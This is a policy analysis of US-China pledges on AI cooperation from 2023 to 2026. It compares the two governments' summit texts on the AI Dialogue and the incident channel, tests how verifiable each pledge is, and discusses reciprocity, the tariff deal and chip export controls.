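# Verifying US-China commitments on AI cooperation: obligations, responsible officials and follow-through

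## What the two governments have pledged on AI since 2023

The United States and China have been making public pledges to each other about artificial intelligence (AI) since November 2023. They have promised to hold talks on its risks, to keep it from controlling nuclear weapons and to open a channel for warnings about AI incidents. In November 2026 they reached an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions. A pledge here means a public statement by a government or leader that it will or will not do something, and verification means judging from evidence whether it has kept its word. People outside both governments lack access to diplomatic cables and intelligence reports, so they have to rely on official texts, officials' remarks, press reports and later events that are publicly visible.

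### The pledges in order

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. That month the two countries recognised a need for formal talks on AI, according to Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from the American weapons laboratory Sandia. Delegations held the first official US-China dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems. Camp and Bachman regard the nuclear agreement as the most significant advance of the period and describe the overall results as "modest". When they wrote in April 2025, Donald Trump had returned to the presidency and his administration had not indicated whether it would continue the talks.

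AI returned to the agenda in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing, the first trip to China by a US president since 2017. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, including who gets to use AI, the news site NOTUS reported. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit has no AI clause. It covers rare earths, Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

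Four months later, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, US and Chinese teams discussed AI in the recurring economic and trade consultations led by Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Both governments then announced an AI Dialogue, which is a series of talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange to follow in the autumn. They also announced an incident channel, a direct line for warnings about AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups that came out of it. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China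 AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on the ChinaTechNews site.

American documents call the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue because Trump prefers that name for the technology. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", with the same legal definition as before (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). AI companies typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, but the Dialogue is not limited to that. Giella found agencies still mixing the two terms, sometimes on a single page, so anyone searching US government websites for signs of activity needs to try both.

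Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. Before the meeting, Bessent said the AI Dialogue would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But on his return he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Trump had also vowed in his speech to the APEC leaders to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit*. The two positions are compatible, since a bilateral understanding is not a global rule, but they suggest that Washington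 has only limited regulation in mind.

The G20 summit of large economies is next, in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Citing unnamed sources, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington saw the summit chiefly as a setting for the two leaders to meet. In an early December speech quoted by the Russian news agency Interfax in *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026), Trump said Xi would attend.

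### Kinds of document, and how firmly they bind

These pledges reached the public in quite different forms, and the form affects how much weight a reader can put on them.

A readout is one government's own account of a meeting. The other side has not agreed to it, and it creates no legal duty. Governments usually, but not always, issue readouts within hours. At the Beijing summit in May, both sides published them after the first day. On the second day, the moderator of a press briefing by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said that neither side had yet produced one and that the public had only interviews with officials and remarks by Trump. An interview is weaker evidence than a readout because the official may be speaking loosely, and another official can correct the remark the next day without withdrawing a document.

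An outcomes list is a government's published list of what a summit agreed. Washington calls its version a fact sheet. China's list from September, printed in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has eight numbered items. An outcomes list is a better source than a readout because the government has chosen points it is willing to have quoted back to it, but it is still one side's text. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the White House reported in September that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Some items are also not pledges. One of China's eight only recalls that the two countries were allies in the Second World War.

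In a joint statement, both governments agree on and publish a single text, so neither can later claim that the other's version was inaccurate. The obligation is still political. Courts have no role, but a government that breaks its word damages its reputation and makes the other side less willing to deal with it again.

Officials sign memoranda of understanding, often at the level of ministries or armed forces. These tend to be more practical than summit texts, covering who calls whom, on which line, and how often the parties meet. Governments generally draft them so as not to create legal obligations, but a document's title alone doesn't determine whether it is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between Gulf foreign ministers were a binding agreement between Qatar and Bahrain because of what the minutes contained. Xinhua's text of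 the September outcomes adds that the Chinese and US militaries have agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so at that point the memorandum was still only a pledge.

None of the US-China pledges on AI since 2023 is a treaty, the firmest of these forms. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, and the parties must carry it out in good faith. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense also needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, which is one reason presidents so often choose a less formal kind of agreement.

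How binding a pledge is does not determine how easily an outsider can check it. A treaty clause that obliges the parties to "cooperate" may be binding and impossible to check. Under the White House's fact sheet from May, which is not legally binding, China is to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028 (with a proportionate amount for 2026), on top of earlier soybean commitments. Trade statistics will show whether it does.

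### Made, implemented, useful

People arguing about US-China agreements often run together three questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether a government made the pledge at all, which can be checked in the texts. The evidence is strongest when the promise appears in both governments' documents in matching words. It is weak for Bessent's AI protocol of May 2026, which rests on an interview and is missing from his own government's list.

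Implementation means doing what the pledge says. The main evidence for it is follow-through, meaning the meetings, documents, staff and procedures that come after a pledge. However, follow-through can happen without implementation. If two governments pledge to open a telephone line and their officials then meet three times to discuss it, they have followed through, but they have not implemented the pledge until the line opens. If they pledged to hold talks, the meeting is the implementation. Trade commitments between the two countries show how implementation can lag behind a pledge. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) reports that at the end of July 2026, more than two months after the Beijing summit, Bessent was still telling reporters that he expected Beijing "to fully meet its commitments" on rare earths and farm goods. His wording suggests that Beijing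 had not yet met them in full.

The last question is whether the pledge led to fewer AI accidents, less chance of one country misreading the other in a crisis, or safer models. This is by far the hardest question to answer, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the pledge. An incident channel could be staffed by trained people at both ends yet never carry a message that changes a decision. AI accidents could become rarer because of better testing inside companies rather than diplomacy. And a government can keep a promise without changing its behavior if it never intended to do what it promised not to do.

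The Woodside pledge is a clear example because all three questions can be answered. The two governments pledged to hold talks and did so six months later. Camp and Bachman call the benefits "modest", which seems fair, though even that assessment gives the talks credit for a nuclear agreement that the two presidents reached themselves.

An outsider can usually make progress on the first two questions, but the answer to the third is mostly still unknown.

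### A five-part test

The wording of a pledge heavily affects whether an outsider can tell if the governments carried it out. Five questions show how. The examples come mostly from trade, where the two governments have had more practice at being specific, and include a tariff truce that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) described in May 2025.

1. Who must act? "The two sides" is nobody in particular. For the talks that were to follow the 2025 truce, the White House named He Lifeng on the Chinese side, and Bessent and the trade representative Jamieson Greer on the American side. If nothing had happened, reporters would have known whom to ask.
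2. What must they do? In May 2026 China undertook to "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of rare earths. A letter could count as addressing a concern. Lifting a named export restriction would be an act, and an exporter could confirm it.
3. By when? Under the 2025 truce the United States suspended a 34% tariff for 90 days. Without a date a pledge can never be late, and a government can describe it as work in progress for years.
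4. To what standard? The farm purchases have a floor in dollars and the suspended tariff had a rate, since a 10% duty stayed in force. The incident channel has no public threshold so far. Berkowitz pointed out that it is unclear what kinds of incident would justify using it.
5. What would an outsider see if they did it, and what if they did not? A tariff cut shows up in customs notices and on importers' bills. A meeting usually produces photographs and a press release, so a long silence after a promised meeting is some evidence that it did not happen, though weak evidence if the officials prefer to meet in private. A promise to refrain is worse. Someone who keeps it leaves no trace, and someone who breaks it has every reason to leave none either.

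The fifth question matters most, and a pledge can pass the other four but fail it. For example, a named general could promise to keep a human in charge of a named weapon from a given date. That promise would be precise, but nobody outside the armed forces could tell whether the general had kept it.

An invented pledge shows the difference that drafting makes. Here is a vague version, in the usual style of summit documents:

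> The two sides will deepen exchanges on the safety testing of advanced AI models.

Neither government could break this promise if it tried. A conversation over lunch would satisfy it, and so, arguably, would an email. For the same reason neither could ever prove to a sceptic that it had kept it. Now a version that someone could check:

> By 31 March 2027, the US Department of Commerce and China's Ministry of Science and Technology will each give the other the complete written procedure it uses to test whether an AI model can break into a computer network unaided. Within seven days of receiving the other's procedure, each will publish the date it was received and the name of the official who received it.

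On 8 April 2027 anyone could check online for two notices. If both were up, the exchange would very probably have taken place. If only the Chinese ministry had posted one, an outsider would know that the United States had delivered its half of the exchange, or at least that China acknowledged it had, and could ask Beijing specifically about China's half. If neither had posted a notice, both departments would need to explain why.

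Bad faith is only one reason governments might prefer the first version. A missed deadline is embarrassing at home, a detailed text takes months to negotiate, and some of the most useful security exchanges would stop if the participants had to announce them. A pledge that fails the test may still be sincere, and officials may even be carrying it out quietly, but an outsider cannot tell.

A pledge can also pass the test without being important. The last item on China's September list, for example, concerns two giant pandas on lease to Zoo Atlanta, which any visitor to the zoo can verify. Even under the model pledge above, the notices would show only that a document changed hands, not that it was the procedure the ministry really uses. A government that wanted the credit without the disclosure could hand over a procedure that its testers had abandoned a year earlier.

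## What the published texts commit each side to do

Both governments published outcomes lists at the end of Xi's state visit in September 2026, each with a passage on AI. The White House released its fact sheet at about 11:30 p.m. Washington time on Friday 25 September, and Xinhua carried the English version of China's list roughly ten hours later. The two passages total about 90 words and are the best evidence of what Washington and Beijing promised each other on AI that month.

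### The September clauses side by side

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), a report by the South Korean news agency Yonhap, quotes the American passage in full. Here it is alongside the Chinese passage.

| Part of the passage | White House fact sheet | China's list |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "The two countries established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "The two sides agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
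| Their purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next meeting | "The next exchange will occur by November 2026" | "The next exchange will occur in November 2026" |
| The incident channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

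The AI passages in the two lists are too similar to have been written separately. The negotiators almost certainly agreed on a common text, which each government then adjusted for its own use. The lists differ much more elsewhere. The White House reported an agreement that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, whereas China wrote that Iran should honour its own commitment not to develop one. The White House also expects China to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028, but coal does not appear in China's list. Since the two governments clearly write different things when they have not settled the wording, the near-identical AI passages are strong evidence that both made the pledge.

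The shared wording is weaker evidence that both governments mean the same thing by "risks and benefits". Both also described the May summit in Beijing in terms of "strategic stability", but Liu compared the two readouts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they attached different meanings to the term. "Risks and benefits" is at least as open to different readings. The clause would allow an American delegation to spend a whole meeting on terrorists getting hold of AI models, and a Chinese one to spend it on how US chip controls keep the benefits of AI from China.

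Three differences remain, and they matter to different degrees.

The first difference is in the verb. The White House reported that the two countries "established" the Dialogue, which, read literally, leaves only its meetings to check. In China's version, they agreed to establish it. This difference should carry little weight, because Xinhua's English text is presumably a translation, and translation can easily change a tense.

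The choice between SI and AI could matter more, because it affects which incidents the channel covers. Suppose an ordinary fraud-detection model at a bank malfunctions and freezes payments in both countries. Nearly everyone would call that an AI incident. It is also an SI incident under Trump's order of 29 September, but not if SI has the narrower meaning that AI companies give to superintelligence. An American official who preferred not to report an incident could cite the narrower meaning, although the president's order would be evidence against that reading. The risk is probably small, but the two texts don't rule it out.

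The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry was more guarded, evidently respecting Trump's choice of term without adopting it. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported on the Saturday, about two hours before Xinhua published China's list, that Beijing "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term.

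The difference in dates could affect whether the commitment is judged to have been met. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. A meeting on 20 November fits the Chinese text, and also fits the American text if "by November" means by the end of that month, though the phrase can also be read as "before November begins". A meeting in December is late under both. It is sensible to treat 30 November as the deadline and an October meeting as early rather than as a breach, since nobody would object to holding the talks early.

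It is less clear what would count as an exchange. Yonhap took the phrase to refer to the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, in which case a few minutes' conversation between the two presidents would be enough. But the word "next" implies a previous exchange, probably the session on Sunday 20 September, when US and Chinese economic officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). If officials held the previous exchange, the next one would more naturally involve officials too. Neither list settles the point, so either government could claim that the Shenzhen meeting fulfilled the commitment, and the other would have no text to cite against that claim.

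Both passages leave out one promise that Xi proposed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that on the Thursday of the visit, Xi suggested to Trump that the two countries could continue their talks on AI, exchange views on its dangers and benefits, and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". The lists include the dialogue and the exchange of views but not the joint guarding, which was the only one of these suggestions that would have had the two governments do more about a danger than discuss it. Quoting the remark as a Chinese or American commitment would be a mistake, because both governments left that promise out of their lists.

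### How the clauses do on the five-part test

| Question | AI Dialogue | Next exchange | Incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Both countries; no ministry or official | Both countries; no ministry or official | Both countries; no ministry or official |
| What must they do? | Exchange views | Hold one exchange | Establish a channel |
| By when? | No frequency and no end date | November 2026 | No date |
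| To what standard? | None | None: no rank, agenda or length | None: no list of incidents, no response time |
| What would an outsider see? | Reports of meetings | A dated statement or photograph from either side | Perhaps an announcement that the line is open, though a working line could also stay secret |

Only the next exchange has a date, so it is the only part of either passage on which a government could be late.

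A single meeting is enough to satisfy the September clause to "exchange views", even if it produces nothing else. The Geneva talks of May 2024 would have fulfilled the clause completely. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that they ended with no joint statement, no specific project and no new rules, though it still considers it meaningful that the talks happened at all. Official descriptions don't help distinguish a productive meeting from an empty one. American officials called the Geneva talks "candid and constructive", and Chinese officials called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". China's account of the September 2026 exchanges, in China Daily, used nearly the same terms: "candid, in-depth and constructive".

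The Dialogue could lapse after one more meeting without either government breaking a commitment. The capital letter suggests a series, and officials would be embarrassed to let a named dialogue end, but neither side undertook to continue it. A firmer commitment, such as "The two sides will meet at least twice a year," would have been easy to write and no longer than the published wording.

The clause on the AI channel is looser still. Both governments had already agreed to establish the channel when the lists came out, but "agree to establish" sets no date for doing so. If no channel exists in 2030, each government could still truthfully say that it agrees to establish one. A few lines further down in China's list, the two militaries are to conclude their memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", wording that the AI clause lacks. That is not a deadline, but an official who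 did nothing for two years could hardly claim to have complied.

The US-China Board of Trade shows how much time can pass between creating a body and its first meeting. The leaders "chartered" the board in May, according to the White House, and the September fact sheet said they had "operationalized" it. CBS News reported that the White House told reporters the board began operating that week. Yet its first meeting was on 13 November, if BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) has the date right, about six months after the charter and seven weeks after the board was said to have begun operating. For the incident channel, the next thing to look for is an official text with a stronger verb, such as "opened" or "operationalized". Evidence of a first call or test would still be needed to show that the channel had been used.

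On tariffs, the White House used the more modest wording. In September it wrote of a consensus on "recommendations" for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, while China's list described the two sides as "reaching an arrangement" for the reduction. The White House's wording proved more accurate, as BigGo Finance reported in November that there was still no final agreement.

### What an announcement by one side proves

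The texts the two governments published in May differ on AI. China announced after the Beijing summit that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters on 19 May that the two countries, as leading AI powers, needed to work together. The White House's fact sheet, published two days earlier, doesn't mention AI, and none of its clauses could plausibly cover an AI dialogue under another name. The closest is the Board of Trade, but its remit is non-sensitive goods, and advanced AI is highly sensitive.

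China said the United States had agreed to the talks, while the United States left them out of its account. This difference does not establish either that the United States agreed or that China made the talks up.

By announcing AI talks on its own, China showed that it was willing to have the world expect them, and it would look foolish if it then refused to attend. The announcement does not bind the United States, whose consent is still in question. A government also has reasons to announce more than its partner has agreed to, since doing so puts pressure on the partner to go along and looks good at home.

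The omission of AI talks from the American fact sheet in May is only weak evidence against the Chinese account, because Washington might well have left them out even if it had agreed to them. The fact sheet listed gains for American farmers, aircraft workers and exporters, and a promise to hold talks with China about AI would have been out of place there. Liu noticed the same difference in the rest of the summit's texts, with Washington advertising deals and Beijing "a doctrine". A flat denial from an American official would have been much stronger evidence against the Chinese account.

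American officials more or less confirmed China's one-sided announcement. Just after the trip, the news site Semafor reported that Bessent had told CNBC the two countries would discuss best practices for keeping AI models out of the hands of "nonstate actors". In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report, based on several sources, that the first AI talks of Trump's presidency would take place before Xi's visit. They did, on 20 September, four months after China's announcement.

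The September claim that the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence" also came from only one side, the White House, but it could be checked immediately. A government that has agreed to use a term can be expected to use it, and China's own list used the old one throughout. That counts directly against the September claim, whereas silence about a future meeting had left the May claim open. Xi may have said something polite that the American side took as agreement.

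Counting headlines would record the Dialogue as three achievements, although it is only one. China announced it in May, and officials held an exchange in September. Five days later, the White House reported that the two countries had "established" it. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) credited the Washington summit with launching it.

### Greer's remark that nothing was new

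US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer seems to have thought the September summit added little. As the visit closed, he said that an AI dialogue had been established but that there were "no specific new AI developments", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), an article on Auton AI News.

The quotation is poorly sourced. Mills gives no link to a recording or transcript and does not say who asked the questions. Greer did speak to the press on Friday 25 September, and the Reuters report ran as Al-Monitor's *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026). The report leads with trade, and The Straits Times' summary of it covers farm goods, medical devices, chips and the tariff truce but does not mention the AI talks. This coverage makes it plausible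 that Greer said something of the kind that day, but it does not confirm the words, which should carry a "reportedly" until a major outlet confirms them.

Suppose the quotation is accurate. Whether it is true depends on what Greer meant by it.

If he meant that the two governments had agreed no rules, limits or standards for AI, the lists support him, since both passages are about talks. The day before, Trump had said he did not expect the summit to produce AI guardrails and wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

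He may also have meant that the presidents added nothing to what their teams had brought them. That reading is defensible too, because the officials had already met on AI, and Berkowitz reported that Bessent focused on creating the channel at the meetings the weekend before the summit.

The September fact sheet included an incident channel, which the May one did not, and gave a month for the next exchange. These additions are small but specific, and they were new to the published record. They contradict Greer if he meant that there was nothing new on AI at all.

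Where Greer's remarks and the fact sheet disagree, the fact sheet is the better guide to what Washington committed to. Timing may explain some of the disagreement. The Straits Times published his remarks online before 10 a.m. Washington time, nearly fourteen hours before the fact sheet came out. He also told reporters to expect the trade details on Monday, but the White House published many of them that same night, so he may not have been working from the final text.

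Mills's article appeared almost six hours after the White House fact sheet, yet it reported that the two sides had agreed only to "discuss" an incident mechanism, whereas the fact sheet used the stronger verb "establish". A reader who relied on the article would have underrated the pledge, though overrating it is the more common mistake.

### The "minimum guardrails" of Shenzhen

In November, a BigGo Finance headline published on the day of the Shenzhen summit overstated the outcome, reporting that the two leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Such an agreement would have been the first between the US and China in 2026 to restrain AI itself, and a sharp change from Trump's position eight weeks earlier.

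The article's source for the phrase is an interview that Trump gave to the American network NBC. The claim grows at each step away from it:

1. In the interview, as BigGo Finance quotes it, Trump said of super intelligence that "we agreed that we both have a strong interest". He then added: "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails." He also said of the guardrails that "we didn't get into the definition".
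2. In the article's opening sentence, the two leaders "agreed to establish" minimum guardrails for "AI safety management".
3. In the headline, they agree on them.

The only thing Trump described as agreed was a strong interest. In the next sentence, he said "we" think guardrails would be good, but it isn't clear whether "we" includes Xi. The verb "establish" and the phrase about safety management come from the article, not from Trump. The passages it quotes from Xi are about trade and the state of relations and don't mention AI.

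The article's quotations of Trump may not be exact. It converts dollar figures into yen and calls the Board of Trade the "Trade Council", which suggests that it was first written in Japanese. If so, the quotations could have been translated into Japanese and then back into English, and anyone relying on the word "minimum" would need the NBC recording.

An official text could still support the claim, but tracing the headline's sources turns up none. BigGo Finance cites no document from either government. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a release issued the same day with both China and super intelligence in its title, promotes a different interview, which Trump gave to Fox News from Shenzhen, and does not list outcomes. A Chinese readout containing the same or an equivalent phrase would greatly strengthen the claim, because the other party would then have confirmed it. Without one, the agreement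 rests on a single leader's description of a private conversation in which, by his own account, the two men did not discuss what they were agreeing to.

The other American statements from those days don't supply the missing definition either. In the same article, Trump says of strong regulation of SI that he "won't allow that", which leaves room for minimum guardrails but hardly suggests that he had just negotiated some. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described the next day, as AsiaOne reported, is at least more specific. It might be what Trump had in mind, but if he had agreed to keep humans in military decisions, he would have had a definition to offer when the subject came up.

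## Whether the obligations are reciprocal

A reciprocal obligation is a duty that each side owes the other, whether both do the same thing or one acts in return for something else. The two governments' published pledges on AI are reciprocal in a loose sense, because nearly every clause has both governments as its subject. They will exchange views, hold another exchange and establish a channel. But reciprocal promises can be too vague to check easily. An outsider would struggle to tell whether two neighbours had kept a promise to help each other out, but could easily check whether they had swapped a ladder for a lawnmower on Saturday as agreed.

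### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

The American political scientist Robert Keohane named these two kinds of deal in a 1986 article, "Reciprocity in International Relations". In specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of equivalent value in a set order or within a set time, and each performs because the other does. In diffuse reciprocity, each side contributes without a timetable or a close measure of equivalence, expecting things to balance out in general. Keohane warned that partners in a specific exchange can quarrel over what counts as equivalent, and that one retaliation can set off another. He also warned that a state relying on diffuse reciprocity can be exploited for years before it is sure this is happening.

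The summit texts refer to both diffuse and specific reciprocity. In the White House's May fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the presidents agree to build relations "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", which is diffuse. China's September list repeats that phrase but also includes a specific exchange, a "reciprocal tariff reduction" worth $30 billion, as Xinhua reported. The AI clauses don't use either word.

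| AI pledge of 2026 | What each side gives | Set time | Kind of reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on AI safety (Bessent, May) | Not stated | None | Diffuse at most |
| AI Dialogue (September) | Its views | None | Diffuse |
| Next exchange (September) | Attendance at one meeting | November | Specific, but nearly costless |
| Incident channel (September) | Its end of the line and, presumably, warnings | None | Diffuse |
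| Sharing methods for testing models (Bessent, November) | Its test methods | None | Diffuse, though easy to make specific |
| Humans involved in military decisions (Bessent, November) | Restraint | None | Diffuse |

The next exchange counts as specific because both sides give the same thing at the same moment. It is also very hard to cheat on, because if one delegation stays away, there is no meeting and the other loses little more than its travel costs.

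### The tariff cuts and the AI Dialogue

In May, China announced both the tariff cuts and the AI talks, but the White House included neither in its fact sheet. Fortune (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry had promised mutual tariff cuts on certain products but had not named them because negotiators were still working out the details.

The Americans designed the tariff deal around equivalence from the start. In June, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) set out its plan for the Board of Trade in its *Request for Comments on the Scope and Operation of a Mechanism* (2026). Each country would consider changing its tariffs on "an equal value of non-sensitive goods", and the two would monitor the results. USTR asked the public how often the board should meet to follow the trade flows and how the countries should share their data.

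On 28 September both governments published their product lists for tariff cuts. China's list covers 1,619 American items, including timber and medical equipment, and the US list covers 77 categories of Chinese goods, such as fireworks and soccer balls, according to ABC News' *US and China release reciprocal $30 billion product lists for tariff cuts* (2026). Tariffs on about 90% of the products are to fall to most-favoured-nation rates, which a country charges most of its trading partners. China's Commerce Ministry said in Beijing Review's *Eighth round of China-U.S. economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus* (2026) that both sides are to make the cuts simultaneously, once each has completed its domestic legal procedures.

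Each side gives lower duties on about $30 billion of the other's goods. Whether that is equal is open to argument, as Keohane would have predicted. ABC News quotes figures of roughly $68 billion for American exports to China in the first seven months of 2026 and about $270 billion for Chinese exports to the United States in the first eight. At that pace, the deal covers about a quarter of a year's American exports but only about 7% of China's. The size of each concession also depends on how far the duties fall. If one country cut its duties by 20 percentage points and the other by 10, the first would give up twice as much revenue on the same $30 billion.

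If either country failed to cut a duty as agreed, the other would find out quickly. Suppose China lowers its duty on American infant formula, but US customs keeps charging the extra duty on Chinese soccer balls. Chinese exporters would know from the first shipment, and anyone else could look up the published rate. China could then restore its own duty on infant formula alone or on the whole list, so its response could be proportionate to the breach.

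In the AI Dialogue, each side gives its views, but one side could share much more than the other. One delegation might bring forty pages on how it tests models for dangerous abilities, while the other brings a prepared statement on the importance of cooperation. Both would have exchanged views, and outsiders couldn't tell from a photograph of the meeting which side had shared more. The official descriptions wouldn't help, since China used the same three adjectives for September's AI exchanges and for a Board of Trade meeting in November.

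Neither side has much to withhold if the other falls short. It could offer less at the next meeting or refuse to attend, but then it would lose whatever it hoped to learn. It could also retaliate on trade, since Bessent and He Lifeng lead both the trade and AI talks, and the Commerce Ministry announced the tariff cuts and the AI Dialogue in one statement. This possibility gives diffuse reciprocity some force. But neither government has publicly stated a link between trade and AI, so an outsider who saw a tariff go up could not tell whether AI was the reason.

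The tariff deal's one large weakness is that it is late. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still described it as unfinished on 20 November, two months after the summit. The promise of simultaneous cuts protects each country from going first and getting nothing back. It also lets either country delay both sets of cuts by being slow with its own procedures, which have no published deadline. Still, everyone can see that the cuts haven't happened, which would not be true if a country failed to share a view.

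### When the Board of Trade began

Specific reciprocity needs a clock, and the two governments date the start of the Board of Trade differently.

Greer and the White House were both calling the board operational in September, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). But on 28 September, China's Commerce Ministry wrote only that the two sides had "agreed to establish" it. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026), the ministry confirmed that the board first met on 13 November, by video link.

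These accounts can all be true, because officials can negotiate in a new body's name before it formally meets. The ministry said in its September statement that they had done so, crediting "multiple rounds of consultations under the Board of Trade framework" with the tariff arrangement. But the first meeting is the better date to use, because either side could have contradicted a report of it, while a government can call a body operational whenever it likes.

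Leaders can also credit a new body with results before it has had time to produce any. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump said in Shenzhen on 19 November that the board had brought "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship". The board had met once, six days earlier. The American goods deficit with China fell by about 32% in 2025, before the board existed, according to USTR's own figures.

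### Why chips stayed out of the talks

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to slow China's progress in AI. Greer said in September that the negotiators had excluded these controls from the talks. The United States wanted to protect a technological lead, according to The Straits Times' summary of his remarks that week. Stanciuc says Beijing has wanted to reopen the controls more consistently than any other issue. The tariff deal also leaves out chips, along with electric vehicles and batteries.

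The two governments' first AI talks, held in Geneva in 2024, gave another reason to keep chips out of talks on safety. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who wanted the export controls lifted, according to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Keeping chips off the agenda makes such a mismatch less likely and means that a quarrel over chips need not end the safety talks. But it also leaves the United States with little to offer that China badly wants.

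The separation was soon tested. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on "remote access to American super intelligence technology". It responds to the worry that a Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre abroad without importing a chip. The rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). It also covers some data-centre access by customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing power in US export rules.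 That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a small data centre by 2026 standards.

The next day, China's Foreign Ministry said such practices "run counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides". The same day, the Commerce Ministry called them a departure from the "important consensus" of the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry specified which understanding it meant.

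A licensing rule for chips breaks no published AI pledge. The September clauses commit the two countries to a dialogue, one more exchange and an incident channel. The pledge it comes closest to breaking is about trade. Under the truce negotiated in Kuala Lumpur in 2025, the US suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed companies. The suspension did not commit the US to never writing another rule, though a Chinese lawyer might argue that the new one brings back part of the suspended rule.

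The rule did damage diffuse reciprocity, the "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" on which the presidents had said they would build relations. China can fairly complain about that, though no text could prove the complaint right or wrong. The specific pledges put China in an awkward position, because cancelling the November exchange in protest would have made China the side that broke a published commitment on AI.

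### Chips for safety

One proposal would deliberately bring chips back into the negotiations. Singer defines "chips for safety" as a deal in which the United States eases its export controls on advanced AI chips and China commits to stronger AI safety measures in return.

The case for it is that it would repair the main defect of the AI Dialogue. The United States would hold something China wants, and could release it in stages and stop if China missed a step. China would then have a reason to accept duties it would otherwise refuse. The AI pledges would start to resemble the tariff deal, with each side giving something up.

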